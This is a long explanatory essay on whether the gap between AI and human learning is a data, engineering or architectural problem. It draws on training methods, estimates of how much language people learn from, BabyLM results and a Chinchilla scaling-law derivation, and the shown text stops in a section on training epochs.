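# Data, engineering or architecture: what separates AI from human cognition on the way to AGI

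## What data problems, engineering problems and architectural limits are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for it, and some researchers also require that it learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Today's language models are far from meeting that requirement because they learn from thousands to a million times more data than a person does. Researchers disagree about what that difference shows. Some expect present systems to reach AGI with more and better data. Some think the data and computing power already exist and that developers need to use them properly. Others think the kind of neural network behind these models cannot reach AGI, regardless of the data it is trained on or the systems built around it.

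The AI systems in this debate can do a great deal. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the independent Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist says its models have answered long-standing open questions in mathematics.

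### How developers make and run a model

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. The architecture is the structure of the chain, meaning which numbers are multiplied together and in what order. The standard architecture for language models is the transformer. Training changes the weights but not the architecture.

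Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computation. Developers split an enormous body of text into tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the weights so that the token that actually comes next would have had a slightly higher probability. These adjustments are meant to reduce the loss, which is the average of −log p over the text, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct token.

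The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models published its whole training procedure in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. Much of this was synthetic data, which models or programs had produced. The team then continued the same prediction task on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including long documents and records of software agents at work. Developers often call this intermediate stage mid-training, as Raschka explains in *The State Of LLMs 2025*.

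Fine-tuning on demonstrations teaches the model to behave like an assistant. Developers collect prompts paired with good responses and train the model to predict the responses, using the same kind of loss as in pretraining.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model learns from its own attempts at a task rather than from responses supplied to it. A program checks each result, for example by running code against tests or comparing a number with the known answer, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. An earlier method scored attempts with a second model trained on human preferences. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a paper on tracing training data, describes RLVR as replacing that second model with "a deterministic rule-based verifier". The researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted on Willison's weblog, writes that models trained this way develop strategies that look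 like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. According to Raschka, developers were applying RLVR mainly to mathematics and code at the end of 2025. The K2 Team has since trained with verifiers on search, tool use and office-style "knowledge work".

RLVR works only if the model already succeeds now and then, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives this as the reason developers also need huge numbers of expert demonstrations. The order of the two stages varies. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned their reasoning model on demonstrations first and used RLVR last. The K2 Team used RLVR first on its largest model, then used demonstrations at the end to fill the remaining gaps. For Olmo 3's larger reasoning model, pretraining and related stages took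 about 47 days, and everything after that took about nine days.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the intelligence comes from the long first stage, which trains a predictor on a very large body of data. *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes the other methods as mostly "harnessing" what this simple process has already produced.

A model's weights normally stop changing when training ends. Any new information about a user's task must then come from the prompt, and adapting to the task using that information is called in-context learning. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, ran into this limitation while planning a home server in the summer of 2026. Memory prices had risen steeply since Claude's knowledge ended in January, and the model kept recommending that he wait for them to fall.

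The harness is the software around the model. It chooses what goes into the prompt, runs the tools the model calls, shortens long histories and carries notes from one step to the next. Thompson's example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which keeps notes in text files that the model can read later. The choice of harness can matter a lot. In one recent test, changing the harness took the same model from solving most of a set of unfamiliar games to solving nearly all of them.

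### What one would have to change

Saying that a shortfall is "a data problem" means little without an experiment. The experiment used here is to ask what one would have to change to remove that shortfall.

- A shortfall is a data problem if changing only the data removes it, with the network, the learning algorithm and the harness left as they were.
- It is an engineering problem if the data stay the same and changing only the model's design or the surrounding software removes it.
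- It is an architectural limit if no data and no software around the present kind of network would remove it.

A single success is enough to show that a failure was a data or engineering problem. If adding ten thousand examples makes the failure disappear, more data was sufficient. An architectural limit is a much bigger claim because it covers every possible dataset and harness, so a single success refutes it. Failed benchmarks can make such a limit more plausible but can't establish it, so people who assert one need an argument about how the network works.

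A shortfall can also have more than one fix. If either extra demonstrations or better note-keeping would work, the shortfall is both a data problem and an engineering problem, and the developer will presumably pick the cheaper fix.

The word "only" is harder to apply in practice, because developers usually change everything at once. For example, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss on a fixed set of its own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. We can't tell from the loss curve alone whether better data, a better design or more computing power caused this. OpenAI mainly credits long-term investment in research and computation, and "research" could cover both data and design.

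The K2 Team trained a conventional model and a redesigned one on the same 22 trillion tokens. The redesigned network uses about a seventh as many parameters for each token, yet it matched the conventional model or stayed within a few points of it on every benchmark. Since the data did not change, this is an engineering gain, but only in computation. Both models needed all 22 trillion tokens, so the result doesn't bring machine learning any closer to human learning.

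RLVR is hard to classify until we specify which change we mean. Patel calls reinforcement learning a kind of synthetic data generation, in which developers use computing power to find good attempts and then train on them. On that view, giving a model a thousand new tasks with checkers changes the training data. Inventing RLVR, however, was a change to the learning procedure.

### A spreadsheet that comes out wrong

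Suppose a firm asks an assistant to fill in its cost workbook every month. The workbook has twelve tabs and a house rule for dividing shared costs between departments, and the totals keep coming out wrong.

The model may have seen too few examples of people doing this sort of work. If so, the firm's supplier could hire accountants to record themselves filling in workbooks and fine-tune the model on the recordings. An industry already supplies this kind of training data. Patel describes job listings for Word specialists who turn old documents into polished files, and estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers and grading rubrics and explain their reasoning. If the recordings fix the failure and nothing else has changed, the firm had a data problem.

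The assistant may instead handle each tab well but lose information between them. For example, it reads an exchange rate on the second tab, but by the ninth, the rate is no longer in the prompt. A quick test is to paste the rate back in at the ninth tab and see whether the total comes out right. If it does, the model could already do the work, and a harness that writes such figures to a file will fix the problem without changing the weights.

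The remaining possibility is harder to classify. A trainee watches a colleague fill in the workbook for three months and does the fourth month alone. Suppose that the assistant gets the house rule right only after training on thousands of examples. A firm that has kept the workbook for fifteen years has 180 of them. By the letter of the test this is a data problem, because enough data would solve it. But those data don't exist, and the firm would have to stay in business for centuries to produce them. (A supplier could try to invent more examples, which raises questions of its own.)

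The test therefore has to specify how many examples the system gets. With unlimited examples, nearly any failure on a fixed task might count as a data problem. If the system gets only three, as the trainee did, fixing the failure requires changing something about how the system learns.

The obvious first step is to put the three finished months in the prompt. According to the essay *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5*, people often claim that language models learn quickly from a prompt even though they learn slowly in training. If the prompt is enough here, the harness only needs to supply those months each time, and the firm had an engineering problem. If it isn't, or if the firm has too many house rules to fit in the prompt, the assistant needs some way to learn a rule and keep it. That might take a new learning algorithm for the same network, or a different network.

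### Two meanings of "engineering"

The two remedies at the end of that example, a better harness and a better learning algorithm, are both called engineering. They are very different projects, and much of the argument about AGI comes from confusing them.

In one sense, engineering means building a system around a model that is already good enough. Vinci Rufus writes in *AGI Requires Systems Engineering, Not Just Model Scaling* that "AGI is an engineering problem, not a model training problem." He proposes combining models with memory, context management and conventional software that follows fixed steps. *AGI Systems*, a chapter in a textbook on machine-learning systems, also treats general intelligence as a problem of systems integration.

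In the other sense, engineering means designing a better way to learn. Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin of the start-up Engram work on continual learning, the ability to pick up lasting skills after deployment without losing old ones. In *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview by the investor Sequoia Capital, they describe the goal as getting new tasks into the model's weights as deeply as pretraining does. Lin does not dismiss the harness and expects the different tools to come together.

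Rufus and the Engram founders could all agree that AGI is an engineering problem, but this would mean little because the term covers different kinds of work. One kind is building software around the present network, and if that is enough, there is no architectural limit. Another is developing a new learning algorithm. Someone who wants one already accepts much of what the critics say about present models, but may or may not think that the transformer can stay.

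The critics are not always precise either. Torrielli (2025), in *AGI is not coming*, objects to the idea that a language model is enough for AGI once memory and planning software are added, and argues that no amount of scaffolding makes up for weights that never change. This counts against the systems builders but not against the Engram project, because freezing the weights is a decision about when to train, and nothing in a transformer's structure requires it. When ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests of general intelligence, launched its competition in 2024, it announced that more scale would not let language models learn new skills and that the field needed "new architectures or algorithms", which are two different diagnoses. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic, calls large language models "deeply flawed imitators" in a keynote that R&D World quotes.

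Patel attributes a version of the data position to the leading laboratories. On this view, much of what an analyst or accountant does is common, so developers can collect examples of it and train on them, even if doing so is wasteful. Patel only partly agrees. He thinks data have driven most recent progress, but also that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether", which more data would not change.

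### Two definitions of AGI

Whether the assistant's slow learning matters depends on what it has to achieve. One family of definitions looks only at performance. OpenAI's charter of 2018, which the evaluation group METR quotes in a survey of definitions, speaks of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". For a survey of experts, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) made the idea more exact. Its AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

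1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
2. Running it costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The cost condition applies to running the system, and neither condition limits how much data is used to train it. An assistant that needed a million workbooks to master accounting would pass if it then did the accounting well and cheaply enough.

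ARC Prize rejects this approach and, in its *ARC-AGI Series*, defines AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". The reasoning comes from François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which argues that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can reach any level of it with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet instead measures how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far it had to generalise. The assistant trained on a million workbooks does badly on this measure even if its totals are perfect.

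Under the learning definition, the efficiency gap between people and machines is a gap to AGI. One still has to measure that gap, and the result depends on whether one counts experience during training or only afterwards. ARC Prize's latest benchmark counts the actions a player takes in an unfamiliar game, which leaves out the enormous quantity of data used to train the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, by this count, the model was more efficient than the typical human tester on nearly every level. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and points out that the games are closed and predictable in ways that the real world is not.

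Under the performance definition, the argument that inefficient learning rules out AGI is missing the premise that slow learning will make the system fail too many of the tasks that count. Tasks like the house rule in the cost workbook, which a trainee picks up in three months and for which no large dataset will ever exist, could support that premise. Failing one such task wouldn't disqualify the assistant under the Institute's definition, which allows failure on a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. But if such tasks make up more than a tenth of an occupation, and the system can't learn them from the few examples available, it doesn't meet this definition either.

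## How much less data people learn from

Any estimate of the data gap between people and machines starts with a guess about how much language a person hears and reads. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes about 2,000 words an hour. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has had roughly 105,000 waking hours by age 18, which gives 210 million words, and Patel's figure is about 200 million tokens. (210 million words would be about 280 million tokens, but the difference is too small to affect the argument.) He estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the ratio close to a million.

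A ratio of a million is near the top of that range, because it requires a model trained on 200 trillion tokens. Ten trillion tokens would give a ratio of 50,000. Many companies keep their totals secret, but the known ones are nearer the bottom of the range. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, whose author tries to explain away most of the gap, lists open models trained on between 14.8 trillion tokens (DeepSeek-V3) and 40 trillion (Llama 4 Scout).

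The amount of language people learn from is also uncertain. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that children at the upper end get about a million words a month from the people around them, and that those who grow up with little language around them get about a tenth of that. By the age of 20, a child at the upper end who becomes a keen reader might reach a total of 400 million words, while a child at the lower end without books would reach about 30 million.

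| Language met by adulthood | Ratio to DeepSeek-V3 | Ratio to Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million words (Frank, lower bound) | 490,000 | 1,300,000 |
| 200 million tokens (Patel) | 74,000 | 200,000 |
| 400 million words (Frank, upper bound) | 37,000 | 100,000 |

The table counts a word as one token, and correcting for that would lower the top and bottom rows by about a quarter. Frank's own ratios were smaller, between a thousand and a hundred thousand, because he compared people with GPT-3 and Chinchilla, which were trained on about half a trillion and one trillion tokens. Training sets have grown a good deal since then.

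Frank adds that children at the bottom of his range still learn to reason about new tasks, such as the rules of a board game at school. The difference also worries people who build the models. *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, from The Transcript Desk, covers an interview with Jeff Dean and three other leaders of Google's Gemini project. The group discusses learning from limited data as the area where models still disappoint, and considers physical interaction and richer feedback as reasons why people learn so efficiently.

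### Sight, sound and touch

Counting only words may understate how much data children learn from. A child who hears "zebra" is usually looking at one, and has already spent years learning to pick out animals. A text-only model has to work out what a zebra is from the words that appear around the name.

How much data the senses add depends on the unit. Patel allows people tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood when the senses are included, which would still be far fewer than the models are trained on. The LessWrong post counts bits and gets the opposite result. It starts with an estimate by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who multiplied two million optic nerve fibres by ten bytes a second and by the 16,000 hours a child is awake before the age of four. His total was about 57 times the size of a large text corpus. The post corrects the rate to about ten bits a second for each fibre,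 based on measurements of guinea-pig retinas, and allows for the overlap between the two eyes. By this estimate, a child's eyes have sent the brain about 2.4 quadrillion bits by the age of 12, some 15 times the information in a 40-trillion-token corpus.

These two estimates are much further apart than they look. A hundred billion tokens spread over a childhood is about 260 tokens a second. The retinal estimate is about three million tokens a second, at the four bits per token that the post uses for text. Neither number measures what a child learns from, because both count repeated input, such as most of what a child sees while staring at a wall for an hour.

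Patel replies that blind and deaf people may lack some abilities tied to the missing sense but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. He adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, makes the same point about deafblind people in the comments under the post. He recalls, without having checked, that more than 99% of sensory data is visual, and more than 99.5% is visual or auditory. If so, a deafblind person receives less than 0.5% of the usual sensory data and still becomes a competent adult.

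Much of the argument depends on that percentage. The post's author thinks hearing, touch, balance and the sense of one's own body might together supply as much data as vision, in which case a blind child loses only about half the data. Halving a language model's training text wouldn't cripple it either, so the reply is fairly weak if the author's estimate is right, though very strong if Byrnes's is.

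Even if Byrnes's figure is right, the reply addresses only the amount of sensory data. Blind children still handle objects, ask questions and find out at once when they have misunderstood. Frank lists this kind of structured, social exchange as a separate explanation for children's efficiency, and a commenter on the post notes that people can look for exactly the information they lack. A model in pretraining can't, because it reads what other people happened to write, in whatever order the developer chose. If this kind of interaction is what matters, better data might help a great deal, but the data would have to respond to the learner, which a larger scrape of the web would not do.

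### What evolution could have supplied

Another argument defending the models is that people also draw on an enormous training set, the experience of their ancestors, through evolution. On this view, pretraining is the model's substitute for evolution, and a fair comparison would set what a person learns in a lifetime against what a model learns after pretraining.

Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold the result. He gives its size as 3 GB, which is four times too large. The genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to specify, so the whole sequence takes six billion bits, or 0.75 GB. (It would take up 3 GB as a text file, with a full byte for each letter.) The smaller size strengthens his argument. Frontier models take up terabytes, and one terabyte could hold over 1,300 genomes. The brain has around 150 trillion synapses, according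 to the LessWrong post, so the genome has one bit for every 25,000 of them, and only some of those bits concern the brain.

Evolution therefore can't have passed down anything like a trained set of weights, but it could have passed down a very good way of learning, because a learning procedure is short. The program that trains a language model, for example, is tiny compared with the weights it produces. Patel thinks evolution found the right settings and loss functions (the targets of learning), and that the brain does the equivalent of training its weights within a lifetime. Frank mentions the proposal that infants start with basic concepts of objects, agents and events, and a rival one that constraints on the brain's structure make such concepts appear quickly.

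Inborn drives are another possible explanation for why people learn from less data. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, points are so rare that a program moving at random almost never finds any. According to the LessWrong post, the Agent57 system beat the standard human benchmark on this game and 56 others by rewarding itself for reaching unfamiliar situations. A drive like curiosity might fit into very little genetic code. But Agent57 is evidence about what a curious program can eventually learn, and is little evidence about how fast such a program learns.

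On this defence, people learn from less data because evolution gave them a better learning procedure. If so, matching them requires either a better learning procedure, which is engineering in the second sense, or a different network. Training on more text would be a way to compensate for having neither.

Patel also has a reply that doesn't depend on genomes. If pretraining makes up for evolution, the model should then learn its next skill from about as little data as an educated person needs, and Patel says it doesn't. A programmer doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language.

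### What an adult already knows

Adults can draw on their own experience as well as their ancestors'. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues tested how much such prior knowledge matters, in an experiment that the LessWrong post describes. They started with a simple platform game, where the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and fetches a key, and removed the cues that make such games easy for people. One version replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks. Another filled the background with textures so that players couldn't tell which surfaces would hold them. In others, things that worked alike looked different, or the game was rotated 90 degrees so that gravity pulled sideways.

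Single changes slowed people down substantially. When the researchers masked the main object cues together, players took over twenty minutes to finish instead of under two. They explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising moves. A curiosity-driven learning program, tested on a smaller game of the same type, was barely affected when the researchers removed the meanings of objects, their visibility or the hints about how to use them, because it had never relied on any of these. It slowed down, however, when similar things stopped looking similar.

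So comparing an adult with a program that starts from nothing mostly compares what they knew beforehand. But the experiment doesn't show where the adults got their knowledge. The effect it measured, in minutes of play, was also only a factor of somewhat more than ten, far below 37,000. Ten is better read as a minimum, because even in the hardest version the players kept a great deal, including ordinary vision, a sense of space and the expectation that objects go on existing.

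### Eighteen years, then thirty hours of driving

Driving is the usual example of human efficiency. Patel gives a teenager about 20 hours of practice, and argues that even if all 16 earlier years count as training data, Waymo and Tesla have needed three to four orders of magnitude more. The LessWrong post's mileages allow a rough check. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles autonomously, and Tesla's customers about 10 billion under supervision. At 30 miles an hour, Waymo's total is about 70 times the waking life of a 16-year-old, and Tesla's about 3,600 times. Only Tesla's fits Patel's range, and a company need not train on every mile its cars drive. (Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, which would push its number up again.)

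The post objects that such comparisons leave out most of the teenager's education, because thirty hours of driving practice adapt a mind that already has nearly two decades of training.

Byrnes accepts this but says his argument was different. In his thought experiment, any general learning algorithm that exists today spends the equivalent of 18 years wandering through virtual worlds, playing *Minecraft*, watching videos and reading books, and then gets 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. Byrnes says that no known algorithm would then be able to drive as well as a person. If one could, someone would have used it already, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

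The author concedes that a few ideas are missing, especially about how to train an internal model of the world that supports learning on the job. But the author gives a much larger version of an existing system, EfficientZero V2, about a 60% chance of learning to drive as well as a human from about two years of varied driving. EfficientZero V2 learns to predict how its environment will respond and plans with those predictions. The larger version would need over a thousand times more memory than Tesla's in-car computer has, so nobody could put it in a car, which would explain why no company has taken Byrnes's shortcut.

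That does weaken the claim that somebody would have done it by now. But it doesn't answer the thought experiment, because the practice time has grown from 30 hours to two years. If the two years mean driving around the clock, that is about 17,500 hours, or nearly 600 times what the teenager gets. The two-year estimate is only a guess, but it comes from the system's own defender. Such a system would still be vastly more efficient than today's self-driving programs. Byrnes's conclusions about how little computing power AGI might need require further premises about the brain.

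### Models on a child's budget

The direct way to study the gap is to give a model only as much language as a child gets. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition run since 2023, does this. Its Strict track allows up to 100 million words, roughly what the organisers think a child hears by age 13, and Strict-Small allows 10 million. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), models may go through the text ten times, with no limit on computation. A Strict entry can therefore process a billion words in total, though only a tenth are new. Byrnes objects to leaving repetition out of the count when comparing models with people, since someone who is replaying a memory isn't taking in anything else.

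*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the contest as having both a scientific purpose and an engineering one, which is to make pretraining cheaper. The main tests cover grammar. In BLiMP, for example, the model is given pairs of sentences that differ in one detail and should assign the grammatical one a higher probability. Other tests cover the properties of everyday things, basic world knowledge and tracking objects through a story.

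A masked language model by Edman and Fraser won Strict-Small in 2025 on the ranking for language tasks. Such a model learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides, rather than by predicting the next word. Edman and Fraser changed the pattern of hidden words as training went on. Other strong entries combined masked and next-word prediction in one model, or used masked diffusion, in which the model restores a text from a heavily masked version. Masking probably helps because each pass over a sentence can hide different words, which gives the model something new to predict.

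All of these changed the learning procedure while keeping the text budget fixed, which makes BabyLM unusually close to the test for an engineering problem. Attempts to make the training more like childhood have done less well. The LessWrong post reports that ordering the material from easy to hard helped little. *BabyBabelLM* (2025), which gathers child-appropriate text in many languages, cites work on English, French and German in which speech addressed to children did not consistently help models learn grammar. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) found that neither dialogue nor reinforcement learning inspired by child development was enough to make a model communicative.

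Until recently, all of this work was on English. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a separate contest. Its winners, Zhao and colleagues, wrote about what such a small model generalises and what it has to memorise.

A model can score well on BabyLM and still fall far short of a child who has had the same number of words. Frank wrote in 2023 that models trained on human-sized data produced incoherent text at best and could not learn from examples in a prompt. Choosing the more grammatical of two sentences doesn't test whether that has changed. He also worried that models would be blamed for failures caused by poor training text. Only 39% of the first BabyLM corpora resembled what children hear, and a child's conversation is about whatever is in front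 of the child. The best written record of such conversation, a collection of transcripts called CHILDES, is too small to train a large model. BabyLM therefore matches the quantity of a child's language but not its quality, so a failure could come from either the training text or the model.

### What the linguists disagree about

Linguists have argued for decades about whether children hear enough language to work out its grammar. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues argue in *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) that they don't. They say children build sentence structures they did not learn from what they hear, so part of the system must be inborn, while language models need enormous amounts of text. They also cite studies in which models learned reversed English as well as normal English. No human language works that way, and they hold that a child's mind would treat it differently.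 They conclude that we can learn nothing useful about human language from these models in their present probabilistic form.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that a model that learned from strings of words isn't necessarily limited to representing strings. Their best example is how English forms questions. To turn "The child who is hungry can wait" into a question, an English speaker moves "can", which belongs to the main clause, and leaves the earlier "is" in place. McCoy and colleagues found in 2018 that recurrent networks, an older design, learned the wrong rule, based on word order. Ahuja and colleagues (2025) used the same training data with a more realistic training objective, and their models learned the rule based on sentence structure.

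The earlier failure looked like a sign that networks need either more examples or inborn grammar, but it went away without any new data. This result doesn't show that a model can learn all of English grammar from a child's share of text, and Futrell and Mahowald don't claim that it does. They ask for more research on the size and variety of training data. Fluent conversation with a frontier model can't settle the question, because the model trained on tens of thousands of times more language than a child gets. Work at BabyLM's scale might settle it, but success would show only that a machine can do without inborn grammar. It wouldn't show whether children do.

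### Three ways to count

Much of the disagreement about sample efficiency comes from people counting different things. Counting all the data a learner has ever had gives the ratios in the table, from tens of thousands to about a million. This is the right count for studying how a mind first learns, but a poor guide to how much data a trained model needs to learn one more skill.

Patel compares the data a student and a model need for each added skill. A student works through a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem and gets far more problems. Most of those attempts are the model's own output, so they use computing power rather than recorded human work. In robotics, recorded human work is in short supply. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, whereas developers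 have collected millions of hours of demonstrations and robots still can't do complex, open-ended jobs. However, robots start with less relevant knowledge than an office assistant does, and there is no reason to expect one ratio to hold for every skill.

The remaining count covers only the examples a trained model needs in its prompt, and by this measure the gap can disappear. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes a dispute over sentences like "The letters that the clerk beside the windows opens are late", where "opens" must agree with "clerk", not "windows". Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that transformers did worse than chance on such sentences. Lampinen (2024) pointed out that the human subjects had received instructions and the models hadn't. He gave Chinchilla two example sentences, which contained less information than the instructions, and the smaller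 version did at least as well as people. The larger version did better than people on almost every structure.

Chinchilla was trained on about 2,500 times more text than Frank's most avid reader had read, so it is very inefficient by that measure even though it matches a person by another. The same pattern can appear in new games, such as those in ARC Prize's benchmark, where one model needed fewer actions than most human testers. The pattern isn't universal, though. Lappin reports that models do well at judging whether one statement follows from another when the test resembles their training data, but that their scores fall quickly when it doesn't.

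A model also loses whatever it learns from examples in its prompt, such as the house rule in the cost workbook, once those examples are gone. Getting it into the weights takes further training, and the amount of data needed for each added skill then matters again.

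## Whether larger models or more text would close the gap

One common explanation for the data gap is that today's models are too small. The brain has 100 to 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, while Patel guesses that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters. Larger networks learn more from each token, so a brain-sized network might need only as much text as a person does. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs, let us estimate how much text the extra size would save.

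### The Chinchilla scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final loss L with this formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the training runs.

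- E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can know for certain what comes after "My favourite colour is".
- A/N^a, the model term, is the extra loss from having too few parameters to capture every pattern.
- B/D^b, the data term, is the extra loss from having seen too little text.

The formula was meant to help developers divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training text. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer who doubles the model has to halve the text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the model and the text should grow at the same rate. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It clearly beat Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same amount of computation.

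### What unlimited parameters would save

Suppose a developer has already found the best split between model and text. Making the model 1% larger now means using 1% less text, and at the best split the benefit and the harm cancel out. The larger model lowers the model term by a percent, and the missing text raises the data term by b percent, so:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The model term is therefore b/a times the data term, and together they equal (1 + b/a) times the data term.

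With unlimited parameters, the model term disappears. The data term can then grow by a factor of 1 + b/a before the loss is back where it started. Since the data term is proportional to 1/D^b, the developer can reduce the text by a factor of:

(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The original constants were a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, which give a factor of about 8.5. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed much of the data from a graph and found that these constants fit it badly. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the error worse. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) and *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted the formula to different collections of web text. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the derivation to each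 fit.

| Fit | a | b | Reduction in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1 times |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.283 | 0.435 | 8.5 times |

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel puts the saving at a factor of about ten and correctly says that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. For any given a, the saving can't exceed e^(1/a), however small b is, and with a = 0.34 that limit is 19. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on about 37,000 times more text than the most avid reader in Frank's range takes in. A saving that large would require a < 0.1.

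A network the size of a brain would save less than one with unlimited parameters. Going from 5 trillion parameters to 100 trillion saves a factor of about four. The 100 trillion figure crudely assumes one parameter per synapse, but even at a thousand parameters per synapse, the saving would stay below the limit in the table.

With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a brain-sized network trained on a person's 200 million tokens would have a loss of about 3.74, equivalent to choosing among 42 equally likely tokens at every step. Chinchilla's loss would be about 1.97, equivalent to choosing among seven. A model with only 54 million parameters could match the brain-sized network after reading 1.4 billion tokens, so if the brain is a very large transformer, it has hardly benefited from its size.

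The saving is much larger for small models trained on far more text than the best split, which is where the derivation starts. Developers often train models this way because small models are cheap to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) describes ratios of 2,000 tokens per parameter. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the formula cuts the text needed by a factor of about 180, mostly by undoing the developer's decision to use extra text in place of a larger model. Some of the measured gap therefore comes from keeping running costs low. But 20 trillion tokens is 50,000 times what the avid reader has read, and dividing by 180 still leaves a factor of nearly 300.

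### What the formula takes for granted

The constants describe one kind of network, trained in one way. A different kind may have different constants or need a different formula. So far, the changes have been modest. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies the same formula to masked diffusion models. The exponents were similar, although the best split used 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than Chinchilla's. But diffusion models are still neural networks trained on text, so their results are weak evidence about a learner that works quite differently.

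The formula also adds the model term and the data term as if they were independent. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that increasing the model and the text together lowers the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. The paper raises the sum of the two terms to a power k, which makes the predictions considerably more accurate when the model is very large or very small for its text. The derivation above still holds, because two models have equal loss under the new formula exactly when their sums are equal. So k drops out and the saving is still (1 + b/a)^(1/b), although a and b have to be fitted again.

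Extrapolation is a bigger worry. A brain-sized network reading 200 million tokens would have one token for every 500,000 parameters, and nobody has trained anything like that. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula did badly on the five runs with the least text for their size, all below 0.4 tokens per parameter. Those runs had losses up to 70% higher than other models trained with similar amounts of computation. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) points out that the formula can't represent overfitting, where a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. An enormous plain transformer trained on little text would probably do worse than the formula suggests.

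Equal loss is also a strange standard for comparing models with people. An imaginary sceptic in *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) remarks that models already beat humans at predicting the next token. People become competent without ever getting good at this task, so no particular value of L corresponds to human intelligence. The sevenfold or eightfold saving and the 37,000-fold gap therefore measure somewhat different things. This weakens any exact comparison, but it doesn't support the claim that the brain is efficient because it is large. That claim relies on how loss falls as transformers grow, and the same curves show that the benefit soon runs out.

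### Getting more out of the same text

The Chinchilla runs used each token once. A developer who is short of text can make several passes over it, called epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeating text for up to about four epochs was almost as good as using new text. According to the summary of their results in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), useful gains continued to about 16 epochs and ended at 40.

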